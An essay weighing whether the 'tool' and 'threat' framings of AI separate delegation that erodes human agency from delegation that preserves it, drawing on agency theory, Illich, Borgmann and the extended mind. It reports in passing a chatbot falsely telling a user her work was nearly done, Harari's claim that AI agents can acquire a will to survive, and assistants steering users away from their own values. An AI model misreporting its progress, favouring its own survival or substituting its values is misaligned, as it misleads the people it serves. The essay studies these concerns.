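# Can calling AI a tool distinguish delegation that erodes human agency from delegation that preserves it?

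## What is delegation, and what could it take from a person?

Delegation is authorising another person, or a system, to do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. People delegate to accountants, deputies and travel agents, and they now delegate much to artificial intelligence (AI). Chatbots draft their letters and advise them on their jobs and relationships. AI agents, which are systems that can act through other software, book tables, buy tickets and send email in their name. Some of this delegation leaves people better able to run their own lives, but some may leave them less able, and it can be hard to tell from outside which is happening.

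Public debate about delegating to AI relies on two descriptions of it. In the tool framing, AI is, or should stay, an instrument that serves purposes people set. In the threat framing, it is an actor or rival that can take decisions and power away from people. Whether either description helps distinguish good delegation from bad depends on what a person could gain or lose by delegating. Economists and organisation theorists were studying that question long before chatbots existed.

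### Principals and agents

The standard account comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They describe a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform some service, and hands over some authority to make decisions along with it. Shareholders and managers are their main case. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can watch the agent, set budgets and write operating rules, all of which Jensen and Meckling count as monitoring. The agent can spend resources on guarantees of good conduct, which they call bonding. Some gap will usually remain even so between the agent's decisions and the ones that would have served the principal best, and the cost of that gap is the residual loss. In their accounting:

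agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Principals accept these drawbacks because nobody has the time or knowledge to manage everything they are responsible for. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) describes delegation as trading some direct control for the agent's competence. It is not always a good trade. *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond) surveys models of when a boss will prefer to delegate and when to keep authority. One rule it examines is the "ally principle", which is to delegate to agents whose goals resemble one's own.

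Much of this carries over to AI. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of the kind a self-serving manager has. But a developer who gives a system an imperfect objective can create the same gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent does. The paper also argues that delegating involves more than splitting a job into parts, because it transfers authority and responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to such agents fails, defines delegation more narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute tasks. The difference matters because a person can hand over the execution and keep the decision, or hand over both.

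Jensen and Meckling's sum has no separate term for the principal's abilities. It hardly needs one for their purposes, because a shareholder who never knew how to run a steel mill loses no skill by hiring a manager. But someone who hands over the writing, planning and deliberation they used to do themselves could lose those skills. Mateescu accordingly makes preserving people's practical capacities one of five conditions for legitimate delegation to AI.

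### What human agency means

The word "agency" can be confusing here because, in economics, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. The psychologist Stanley Milgram similarly used "agentic state" for the condition of people who merely carry out someone else's wishes. Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World* describes a conference where the computer scientist Dan Lizotte contrasted Milgram's usage with the more familiar one, in which agency means something close to autonomy. Human agency, in this familiar sense, is a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them to shape what happens.

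Researchers define agency in different words but largely agree. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, defines it as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) puts more weight on reflection and choice. The psychologist Albert Bandura includes planning ahead, regulating one's conduct and examining one's thinking.

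In *Agency*, Bandura also distinguishes three forms of agency. People exercise individual agency over what they can control themselves, and collective agency when they act together. The third form, proxy agency, bears directly on delegation. People exercise it when they get others who have the means or knowledge to act for them to get what they want. A patient who chooses a good surgeon is exercising agency, even though she will be unconscious during the operation. So the fact that somebody else does the work doesn't by itself make delegation a loss of agency.

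Delegating to a driverless taxi works the same way as delegating to a surgeon. The passenger chooses the destination and delegates the means of getting there to the vehicle. As Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI*, nobody could use such a taxi if the rider had to specify every turn of the wheel. They treat agency as a bundle of capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control, and the taxi has several of these.

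### Four things at stake

Delegation can strengthen or weaken four things: the match between the results and the person's values, the person's ability to do or judge the work, their power to revoke or correct what they have delegated, and their feeling of being in charge. People often lump these together as "control", but each can easily change without the others, so a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in the rest.

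Delegation can produce a result that doesn't match a person's values. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote test conversations in which a simulated user holds a highly unconventional value, such as a concern with palindromes, and faces a choice between honouring it and getting something most people would want, such as money. An assistant that steers this user towards the money may leave them richer and pleased with the advice. The user has lost no skill and may still be free to change their mind, but the result reflects somebody else's priorities. The researchers chose unusual values to see whether an assistant serves the user's aim or substitutes a more ordinary one.

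A person's abilities can decline while their results improve. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home and office visits between April and June 2025. One American participant, whom they call Travis, used AI to extend his data analysis skills and described the help as a "bright light of relief". He also caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and told himself to do it in his head because he was getting dumb. Nobody tested his arithmetic, so this is better evidence that he was worried than that he had lost any skill. But the worry is coherent, because his analyses could improve every month while he became less able to produce one, or to spot a bad one, on his own.

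The power to revoke or correct includes both withdrawing an agent's authority and undoing what the agent has already done with it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns automated agents acting through people's online accounts, treats revocation as part of the definition of delegation, because without it, delegation starts to resemble handing the account over. Whether an action can be undone depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible, but sending one to an outsider, executing a trade or deleting a database as irreversible. Having either power doesn't guarantee that a person can use it well. Someone who lets an agent run their finances for ten years might still be able to switch it off, but no longer understand their finances well enough to know when they should. Conversely, a fluent writer whose agent sends a clumsy letter has the skill to see what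 is wrong with it but cannot get it back.

Feeling in charge is the least reliable guide to the other three. Rhonda, another of Beacock and colleagues' participants, runs a small business and asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and estimated that AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her human potential to over 80. Her estimate had some basis, since she credited AI with helping her recognise signs of spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Still, her sense of being more capable largely survived the chatbot's failure, and the researchers caution that such boosts may not turn into lasting capacity. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of AI in creative work, similarly treats felt agency as something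 to measure separately, because it does not reliably track what a person contributed and cannot be calculated from how the user and AI divided the work. A person may also feel like a bystander to work they directed.

### Two senses of "tool use"

In ordinary speech, a person who uses AI as a tool uses it for their own purpose, as they might use a calculator. But developers say "tool use" when the AI itself operates other software, and they call each such action a tool call.

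Anthropic's documentation page *Tool use with Claude* describes how its Claude models use tools. A developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, such as one that looks up the weather. The model then either answers a request directly or returns a structured call that names a tool and its inputs. A program runs the tool and passes the result back, and the model continues. By default, the model determines whether to call a tool, but developers can require a call. The model may also fill in inputs that nobody supplied. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model may ask where or guess New York.

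In this second sense, the AI is the one using the tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A log full of tool use therefore cannot show whether people are using AI as a tool. For example, before an agent calls a tool to send an email, a person may have decided every detail of the email or none of them.

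### Ana and Ben

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Ana and Ben, who are strangers, each need to write to a sibling about who will care for their mother. Each asks an AI agent for help, and each agent writes a message and sends it once its user approves.

Ana has already decided what she wants, after thinking about what her mother needs, what she can manage herself and what it is fair to ask of her brother. She explains this to the AI and reads its draft before approving it. She could have written the draft herself, and would have if her evening had been free.

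Ben has not decided what to do. He describes the situation to the AI and asks it to work out what should happen and propose it to his sister. The AI writes a draft, and he approves it without reading it.

Both sessions contain one prompt, one draft and one human approval, after which the agent sends the message with a single tool call. The two messages could be identical.

Like the taxi passenger, Ana has delegated the means and kept the end. Ben has delegated the end as well, though his question is mostly about which end to choose. Tomašev and colleagues note that when a task's success criteria are a matter of preference, as in designing a logo, a person typically needs to specify the values and give feedback along the way. Deciding how to share the care of a parent is surely a stronger case, and Ben has supplied neither the values nor the feedback.

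Ben may not have lost on every count. If the AI proposed what he would have chosen after a week's thought, the result fits his values, though by luck. If instead the message commits him to judgements that are not his own, he is in what researchers call situational disempowerment. Sending one message unread will not take away his ability to write to his sister or to think about his mother, although making a habit of it might. Until the moment of approval, he had the same power as Ana to stop or correct the agent, but he didn't use it. After approval, neither of them could unsend anything. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the point that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI-made text does not by itself establish control over the action the text carries out. Ben may well feel more in charge than Ana does, because he has dealt with a problem that was hanging over him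 an hour ago.

Ben's request can also be defended, because people who are exhausted or grieving do ask a trusted friend to decide for them, and proxy agency seems to leave room for that. Sturgeon and colleagues test the same kind of request with a simulated user who asks the assistant to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer, and offers a reason such as stress. The assistant scores better if it hands the decision back. They openly state that this scoring assumes people should not rely on present-day assistants for consequential decisions in a single brief exchange. Someone who rejects that assumption can think Ben was entitled to ask. Even then, his case differs from leaving a decision to a friend and hearing what the friend decided, because Ben has made his sister an offer and does not know what it is.

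## What do people claim when they call AI a tool or a threat?

Ben's agent did what he asked, so it is natural to say he used it as a tool. It also decided a question that was his to decide, which is close to what people fear when they call AI a threat. Both descriptions seem to fit his case, which is possible because people who use these words may be talking about what AI is, how people should use it, or what happened on one occasion.

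### The case for calling AI a tool

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, describes three ways people publicly talk about AI: as a competitor that displaces people, as a collaborator that shares agency with them, or as a tool they use for their own goals. She defends the tool framing and objects to "collaborator" because collaboration requires parties of similar status who can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. She also objects to "competitor" because it shifts agency from individuals to machines, or more accurately to whoever designs and controls them.

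Margaryan's positive argument rests on defining an agent as something that acts with "forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity". Roughly, this means that an agent plans, intends, regulates and examines what it does, as in Bandura's account. She holds that machines currently have none of these features.

She also draws on Ober and Tasioulas (2024), who give the tool framing a fuller philosophical basis in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*. Like Aristotle, they hold that people flourish by exercising their capacities for reason, social life and communication. They argue that an "intelligent tool" should help people exercise those capacities more fully and should not systematically replace human effort in work, personal relations, art or politics, though they welcome handing over work that is dangerous, demeaning or tedious. In their view, people should decide what is worth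 pursuing and how they may rightly pursue it before they bring in the tool.

Ober and Tasioulas think present AI systems are suited to being tools because they can pursue a goal but cannot consider whether they should have it. They also think it would be wrong to use a machine with human-like reason as a tool, if one were ever built, and that doing so would repeat Aristotle's attempt to justify slavery by describing some people as living instruments.

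The division of labour they recommend is much older than chatbots. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into a comparable form. He was also embarrassed to notice that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. The record covers only one man, but it supports a good argument for delegation. Someone who hands over the plotting can choose problems because they matter, so giving up a task can widen the range of aims they can pursue.

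Even so, Licklider is an awkward precursor to the tool framing. Margaryan fairly places him among those who see the computer as a collaborator, but she quotes him as saying that "mechanically-extended man" would set the goals. In the 1960 paper, that phrase refers to an older kind of machine that merely extends the arm or eye. Licklider contrasts this with his own hope that people would think with a computer as they think with a colleague. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

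The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call AI a tool, but for different reasons. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming rivals to people. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", a passage oliviahelens quotes in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems, where an AI cannot remove them by improving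 its own design. Their confidence therefore depends much less than Margaryan's on how AI works internally.

### The case for calling AI a threat

Margaryan was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Harari called AI the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and said it could take power away from people. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes a longer version he gave at Davos in January 2026. He said there that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or murder someone, while AI is a knife that can make that decision itself.

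Harari also told a story, part myth and part history, about how the Anglo-Saxons came to rule Britain. Vortigern, king of the Britons, hired them as mercenaries against the Picts and the Scots. They fought well, noticed that their employers were weak and divided, and took the country. Harari argued that everyone understands that a mercenary has a mind of his own, but leaders who want AI to fight their wars don't think of AI that way.

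Two of his less dramatic examples bear more directly on everyday delegation. He asked the audience whether they would follow a human financial adviser they can empathise with or an AI adviser that has no life story or feelings but gives better advice. In this case, people hand over the decision voluntarily because they benefit from doing so. He then imagined a financial system, devised by AIs, that no human can understand. He compared people in that system to horses, which can see that they are being exchanged for a few shiny coins but don't understand money.

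Harari and Margaryan disagree partly because they define "agent" differently. Harari calls something an agent if it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. Margaryan requires that it also reflect on its own purposes. A system could easily meet his standard and fail hers, and then both would be right about it. Harari even told the Davos audience that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is no evidence they feel anything. But he also said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and on that point he and Margaryan disagree about more than the definition.

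People who call AI a tool and people who call it a threat may also share a goal. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* calls for closing off the path to uncontrollable AI and superintelligence, a strong form of the threat framing, but it also urges that AI remain "a human tool". Here "tool" expresses a hope about what AI will remain, along with a fear that it may not.

### "Tool" as a description of AI

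If "tool" describes what AI is, Ana and Ben both used a tool, since they could have used the same agent. If that agent lacks intention or self-reflection, it lacked them in both conversations.

The description doesn't protect Ben even if it is true. A message about who will care for his mother has to rank somebody's time, money and comfort above somebody else's. If the ranking isn't Ben's, it came from elsewhere, such as the system's training or its developer's instructions. Margaryan warns that people who accept AI as a tool may still come to depend on the logic built into it and lose some of their autonomy.

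The word "tool" fits the agents of 2026 less well than it fit chatbots. Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* describes OpenClaw, an assistant that can take over all kinds of computer tasks once a user gives it permission, and notes the security worries about giving an agent access to someone's whole digital life. Platformer reviewed Town, a more cautious product that connects to a user's email and calendar and takes limited action for them. Other agents buy things. If a tool is something that a person operates step by step, none of these agents is a tool, and neither is a driverless taxi. Dron argues in *Just a metatool?* that generative AI is not a tool even on a broader definition, though he says he is unsure about much of his argument.

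Ober and Tasioulas had already conceded that AI systems run without human guidance beyond a certain point and produce outcomes that designers and users don't fully control or predict. They still call such systems tools, because the systems don't question the goals they pursue. Some of their evidence is dated, since it relies on the missing common sense and bizarre errors of models from GPT-4's generation. But better models don't by themselves refute the central claim, because a system could stop making silly mistakes and still be unable to reconsider its goals.

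Users can't do much with it, though. Imagine an agent that looks for a flight, finds it full, compares two alternatives and books the one that still gets its user to a meeting on time. The agent looks as if it is thinking ahead and regulating its own conduct. Margaryan could answer that it only looks that way, and that it is a mistake to equate the workings of an algorithm with agency. That may be right, but if no behaviour would count as evidence of agency, users can't find out whether an agent has any by watching it. And Ben could be certain that it has none and still not know whether to let it decide about his mother.

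In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would change their minds about the pace of AI. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked about a general assistant that, in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan replied that it would "significantly change my evaluation" of how quickly AI will affect the world. This concession concerns his forecast and doesn't affect his view that people should stay in control.

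### "Tool" as a rule for using AI

Almost everyone in the debate can agree that AI ought to remain a tool, including people who doubt that it will. But agreeing on that goal doesn't show whether Ana or Ben has met it. Both wanted help with a hard message and got it. Ben could sincerely promise to keep AI a tool and still send it the same request tomorrow.

Ober and Tasioulas make the rule more specific by naming personal relations among the things machines should not take over. Working out with a sister how to look after a parent surely belongs there. But they object to replacing human effort systematically, and Ben has sent only one message. Ana's case is not obviously acceptable either, since her brother also received a machine-written letter, and some families would mind that more than anything Ben did. To rank the two cases, a reader needs a view about which parts of family life people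 should do themselves. Ober and Tasioulas have such a view, but it doesn't depend on the word "tool".

The rule that AI should stay a tool is harder to apply when people keep their job titles but no longer make the decisions. Cotra asked Narayanan about a future in which humans are chief executives on paper but must let AI make all their decisions because every competitor does. Narayanan answered that "we're definitely headed for that world", but he was not sure it was a safety risk. He expects the change to take decades, with jobs shifting towards whatever AI cannot yet do, and compares it to the way companies came to depend on the internet. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence through many individually sensible handovers to AI, would find his answer too relaxed. Either way, the rule would not help those executives much, because they could truthfully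 say that they own the company, set its targets and can switch the system off.

### "Tool" as a matter of who set the ends

Someone who calls AI a tool may also mean that, on a given occasion, the user supplied the purpose and the AI served it. Margaryan means this when she describes a person acting through AI towards an outcome driven by their own goals. This meaning distinguishes Ana's case from Ben's, because Ana had decided what she wanted and Ben had not.

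But it does so only with the help of facts about Ana and Ben. We could not learn from inspecting the agent that Ana had thought the matter through. So saying that Ana used AI as a tool is a short way of reporting what we already know about her, and anyone who didn't know it could not apply the label.

Whether a user has set the purpose also depends on which ends we count. Ben did have a purpose, because he wanted his mother looked after and the question off his mind. Ana may have left the AI to choose how apologetic to sound, which could matter a good deal to her brother. Almost any user has set the purpose if we describe it broadly enough, and almost none has if we describe it in enough detail. Licklider observed that people gave computers of his day a course to follow, step by step, but gave other people goals. Nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles, he wrote, with a detailed specification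 of the route. Ana and Ben both gave their agents a goal, as people now routinely do, but they differ in how much of what they cared about was still undecided when they gave it.

The order of events is a less reliable guide than Ober and Tasioulas suggest. Suppose Ben had instead spent an hour going through the options with the AI, rejected two of its plans, and realised, while explaining why, that he wanted his mother to live near him. He had no settled aim when he began, so by their standard he used the tool too early. Yet the aim he ended with could well be his own. Licklider wanted computers to help with this stage of thinking, and cited the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the question is not "What is the answer?" but "What is the question?" It seems to matter whether Ben did the work of forming the aim, not when he did it. But an hour of conversation would also give the AI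 more chances to steer him, possibly without him or an onlooker noticing.

Calling AI a threat doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben any better than calling it a tool does. Both gave an agent the power to write to a member of their family, so if such agents are dangerous, both took the risk. Ana's careful reading would not help her if the agent sent something other than the draft she approved. The story of the mercenaries fits Ben's case poorly, because they took power from Vortigern, whereas Ben gave his decision away. A perfectly obedient AI with no will of its own would still have made the decision, because he had asked it to. Harari's financial adviser is a much closer match, but there the outcome depends on how the client chooses to follow advice, which is again a fact about the person.

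### Does the label change what people do?

Calling AI a tool might affect how people delegate to it, even if the word can't distinguish delegation that erodes agency from delegation that preserves it. Margaryan argues that the way people talk about AI shapes how they design, regulate and use it. If so, calling an assistant a tool might lead users to check its work, as a carpenter checks a level, or to trust it as they trust a calculator. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign users different descriptions of an assistant and observe how they use it.

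*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) comes fairly close to addressing this question as it applies to responsibility. It argues that employees hold themselves more responsible for bad outcomes when paired with an AI than when paired with a colleague. In its first study, participants (average age 39.9) imagined assessing and approving loan applications with a randomly assigned AI or human partner. They then divided responsibility between themselves and the partner on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The researchers also measured how well participants thought the team performed, in case people expected more from one kind of partner.

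The thesis is believable, since a colleague can take a share of the blame and software can't. It would also be mildly encouraging for anyone who wants people to stay in charge. But these participants were imagining a job, and people can accept responsibility without exercising judgement, as Ben would if he set his slider to 100 for a message he had never read.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied cooperation in a group game where participants chose how much to contribute and the researchers labelled one teammate as either an AI or a human. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. Average ratings of trust, fairness, cohesion and pressure to conform did not differ significantly between the two versions (all p > .10, so differences of that size could easily arise by chance). On one survey item, though, people with an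 AI-labelled teammate reported feeling slightly less need to match what the group expected of them.

Participants in the AI version saw their teammate more as a tool than as a teammate, but cooperated at similar levels. Most said they wouldn't blame the AI for failures. Among them, people who reported more trust contributed more (b = 7.33, p = .006). The researchers did not assign trust at random, so those who trusted the AI more may have been more cooperative to begin with.

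Both experiments compare an AI with a human, so they don't show whether people rely on the same AI differently when it is called a tool rather than a partner or agent. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant with the same planted errors, change only the description, and count how many errors each group let through.

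## Can theories of technology tell helpful tools from harmful ones?

People who call AI "only a tool" often have in mind something like Harari's knife, which does what its user wants and leaves the user unchanged. Several philosophers and critics of technology argue that tools do change what people notice, want and can do, and have tried to say which of these changes are good. A successful criterion should distinguish Ana, who had made up her mind before she delegated, from Ben, who had not.

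### Illich on tools that defeat their purpose

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) argued that modern institutions tend to cross two thresholds, or watersheds. They first become measurably better at solving a clear problem, but past the second watershed, further growth works against their original purpose. In medicine, his main example, he put the first watershed at around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have better than even odds of getting an effective treatment from a medical graduate. He thought medicine had passed the second by the mid-1950s, when it was creating new kinds of disease and professionals had taken over so much that families could hardly care for their own sick relatives. He saw the same pattern in motor transport, where vehicles eventually created more distance than they helped people cross and society spent more time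 on traffic than it saved.

Illich used "tool" for anything people design for a purpose, including schools and legal codes. He called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One person's use should not restrict another's, nobody should need a certificate to use it, and nobody should have to use it just because it exists. It should also let users express their own meaning in what they do. Industrial tools let their designers determine the meaning and expectations of other people. Whether a tool is convivial does not depend, in principle, on how advanced its technology is. Illich's examples of convivial tools include the telephone, which lets anybody with a coin call the person of their choice and say what they want.

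An AI agent meets most of these standards. Ana and Ben each used one freely, without a certificate, for a purpose of their own. Ben's agent differed from a telephone in that it composed his whole side of the conversation, but it would have written down his own view if he'd had one to give it. Illich's criterion doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it concerns what a tool allows people to do, and the agent allowed Ana and Ben to do the same things.

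Illich left this gap deliberately. He wrote that his subject was "tools and not intentions", and that he would study the structure of tools rather than the character of their users. This makes sense when deciding whether a city needs a motorway, because the attitude of any one driver hardly matters. It works badly for a general-purpose agent, which the same person can use in both Ana's way and Ben's way on the same day. Illich also meant his criteria as guidelines for a society's whole collection of tools, and warned against applying them mechanically.

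Illich's idea of a second watershed, the point where the added harm of further growth begins to outweigh the added benefit, is easier to apply to one person. Suppose Ben uses the agent because he wants to stay on good terms with his sister, and by the tenth message she feels that she is dealing with a machine. More help from the agent now defeats his purpose in using it. But the threshold is hard to find, since by Illich's own account nobody can add up harms such as illusion and loneliness in numbers. Ben would probably learn from his sister, some time afterwards, that he had crossed it.

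### Borgmann and Verbeek on engagement

The philosopher Albert Borgmann looked at what people do when they use a technology. Humanum Review's *The Difference Between Things and Devices* explains his contrast between a wood fire and central heating. A fire could burn people, and keeping it going took constant work, some skill and attention. Central heating supplies the warmth without the work. Borgmann calls the fire a thing, because people cannot use it without getting involved with it and its surroundings, and the heating a device, because it delivers a commodity while its machinery stays out of sight. Devices make goods available, which Borgmann defines as "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy" in a passage quoted in *What Things Do (Part 6)*, a blog review.

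Borgmann did not object to warm houses, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains that he worried about the spread of the pattern. As devices gradually replace what he called focal things and practices, which engage people fully and orient their lives, people become less involved with the world and with each other. In *What Things Do*, his review of a critic's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Borgmann sums up his own theory and describes the effects of devices as beneficial at first but increasingly debilitating. This is close to Illich's second watershed, except that Borgmann locates the damage in what people no longer do.

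Ben received a plan for his mother without the work of making it, much as a householder receives heat from a radiator. Ana did the difficult part herself, so we can rank the two cases using Borgmann's contrast, which we couldn't do using Illich's criteria. But Ana's delegation is still partly open to Borgmann's criticism, because she too received a finished letter without the work of writing it, and finding the words for a brother may be part of caring about him.

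But a person can be less engaged in a task without having less agency. The surgical patient loses no agency by being unconscious, and Licklider stood to gain some by plotting fewer graphs. Conversely, someone who must tend a fire from morning to night is fully engaged but may have little say over their life. To use Borgmann's contrast, a person must first know which activities are worth doing for themselves. This is easy to judge when the activity is deciding how to look after a parent, but harder for most delegated tasks.

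The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whose book Borgmann was reviewing, accepts that engagement matters but thinks devices can provide it too. He had already answered Borgmann in an essay on information technology, *Devices of Engagement* (Verbeek, 2002). The version of Ben who finds out what he wants by arguing with the AI for an hour would support Verbeek's objection, because he is using a device and it engages him more than a quick phone call to his sister would have.

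Verbeek's own theory, in *What Things Do*, is that technologies mediate human action by helping to shape what people perceive and what they choose. An AI that offers Ben three plans also presents his situation as one with three options. If each plan comes with a price, he will find the cost hard to overlook but may easily miss his mother's wish to stay near her friends. Ana, too, may read a fluent draft that is a little more conciliatory than she intended and decide that this was what she meant all along.

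If Verbeek is right, AI changes everyone who uses it, so good delegation cannot require users to remain unchanged. People can still examine how a particular system influences them, and designers can change that influence. This is useful advice for a company deciding whether its assistant should propose plans or first ask what the user cares about. But it is not enough to distinguish Ana's case from Ben's, because mediation occurs in both and Verbeek's readers still need a standard for telling good influence from bad.

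### When reliance becomes part of thinking

The three theories so far treat heavy reliance on a technology mainly as something to be wary of. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, make the best case that it can extend a person's mind. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that when players do this, pressing the button is part of their thinking. They hold that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside.

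Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs by imagining Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, taking the notebook away to make Otto more independent would remove part of his mind.

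Clark and Chalmers don't count every notebook as part of its user's mind. They list four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They say it is arguable whether the last feature is required, since people may also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

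The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who hold that marks in a notebook mean something only by convention, while thoughts have meaning of their own. They add that brains and notebooks work too differently for one science to cover both. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replies that people can think with imagined Venn diagrams, whose meaning is also conventional, and that the processes inside the head may be just as varied. This dispute matters less for delegation than for the philosophy of mind, because Otto is badly off without his notebook whether or not it is part of his mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, and not part of their mind, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what they are cutting off.

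### Ben fits the conditions better than Ana

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for stored information, so applying them to an agent that drafts messages takes some stretching. With that allowance, they come out like this:

| Condition | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely acts without consulting it | No, she would have written the letter herself on a free evening | Not after one message, but yes if he makes a habit of it |
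| Easy to get at | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically endorses what it provides | No, she reads the draft first | Yes, he approves it unread |
| Consciously endorsed the content earlier, which is why it is there | Largely, since she told the agent what she had decided | No |

Ben fits the conditions better than Ana because she checks and he doesn't. He would fit better still if he relied on the agent for every hard decision. Only past endorsement favours Ana, and Clark and Chalmers were prepared to give up that condition. Clark leaves it out when he restates the other three in *Memento's Revenge*. He also says there that, for endorsement to be automatic, the person should not usually scrutinise the information critically and should trust it about as much as a clear memory.

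Clark concludes that searching Google on a phone would not count as part of a person's mind, because people don't automatically trust what they find. But whether they do depends on the user. Clark and Chalmers allow that the internet might qualify for someone who is skilled with computers and unusually reliant on and trusting of them. A person could therefore bring a search engine or a chatbot closer to being part of their mind just by no longer questioning its answers.

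People do trust AI in this way when they shouldn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave offered 1,372 participants an AI assistant for reasoning problems. People given faulty advice were less accurate than those with no AI, and consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it misled them. These were short test questions, and people may be more careful when the question concerns their mothers. Still, participants evidently trusted the assistant readily whether its advice was good or bad.

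Clark and Chalmers could fairly reply that they never set out to say when reliance is wise. They also imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their account, he believes the museum is there and walks to the wrong place, just as Inga would if she misremembered. The notebook can be part of his mind even when it is wrong. This reply defends their theory of belief, but it means that showing an AI to be part of someone's thinking would not show that it had enlarged their agency.

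Otto can also skip checking his notebook because he wrote it and presumably judged each entry when he put it in. An AI produces new text every time, so the user has no earlier judgment to rely on. A user can sometimes make up for this by testing the system on a kind of task, such as arithmetic, and then trusting it on similar ones, as people do with calculators. Ben can't test an agent this way on what he owes his mother, because he has not worked out what would count as a right answer.

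Clark calls for more scrutiny in his later work on generative AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises his 2025 view as being that AI systems can in principle become components of extended thinking, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical practices that keep the thinking they hand over from degrading the thinking they do themselves. These practices are hard to reconcile with a requirement that people rarely question what the system provides. People might manage both by scrutinising a system before relying on it and checking it again from time to time, though Clark's three conditions require much less than that.

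Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, connected a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, so that it could look up passages before answering in his style. They asked whether this "Digital Andy" was an extended system, with the store as part of it, and concluded that it was not. Their conclusion is about whether the store extends the model, and does not settle whether a model can extend the mind of the person using it.

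*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) accepts that scrutiny conflicts with endorsement and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". It prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic endorsement. An extender can let someone do more, but their own ability may atrophy, they may come to depend on the extender, and others may manipulate them through it. On this account, Ana's checking no longer counts against her. But Ben's agent could also be an extender, so the two cases have to be distinguished by these risks, and only evidence about Ben over time could show whether any of them had come about.

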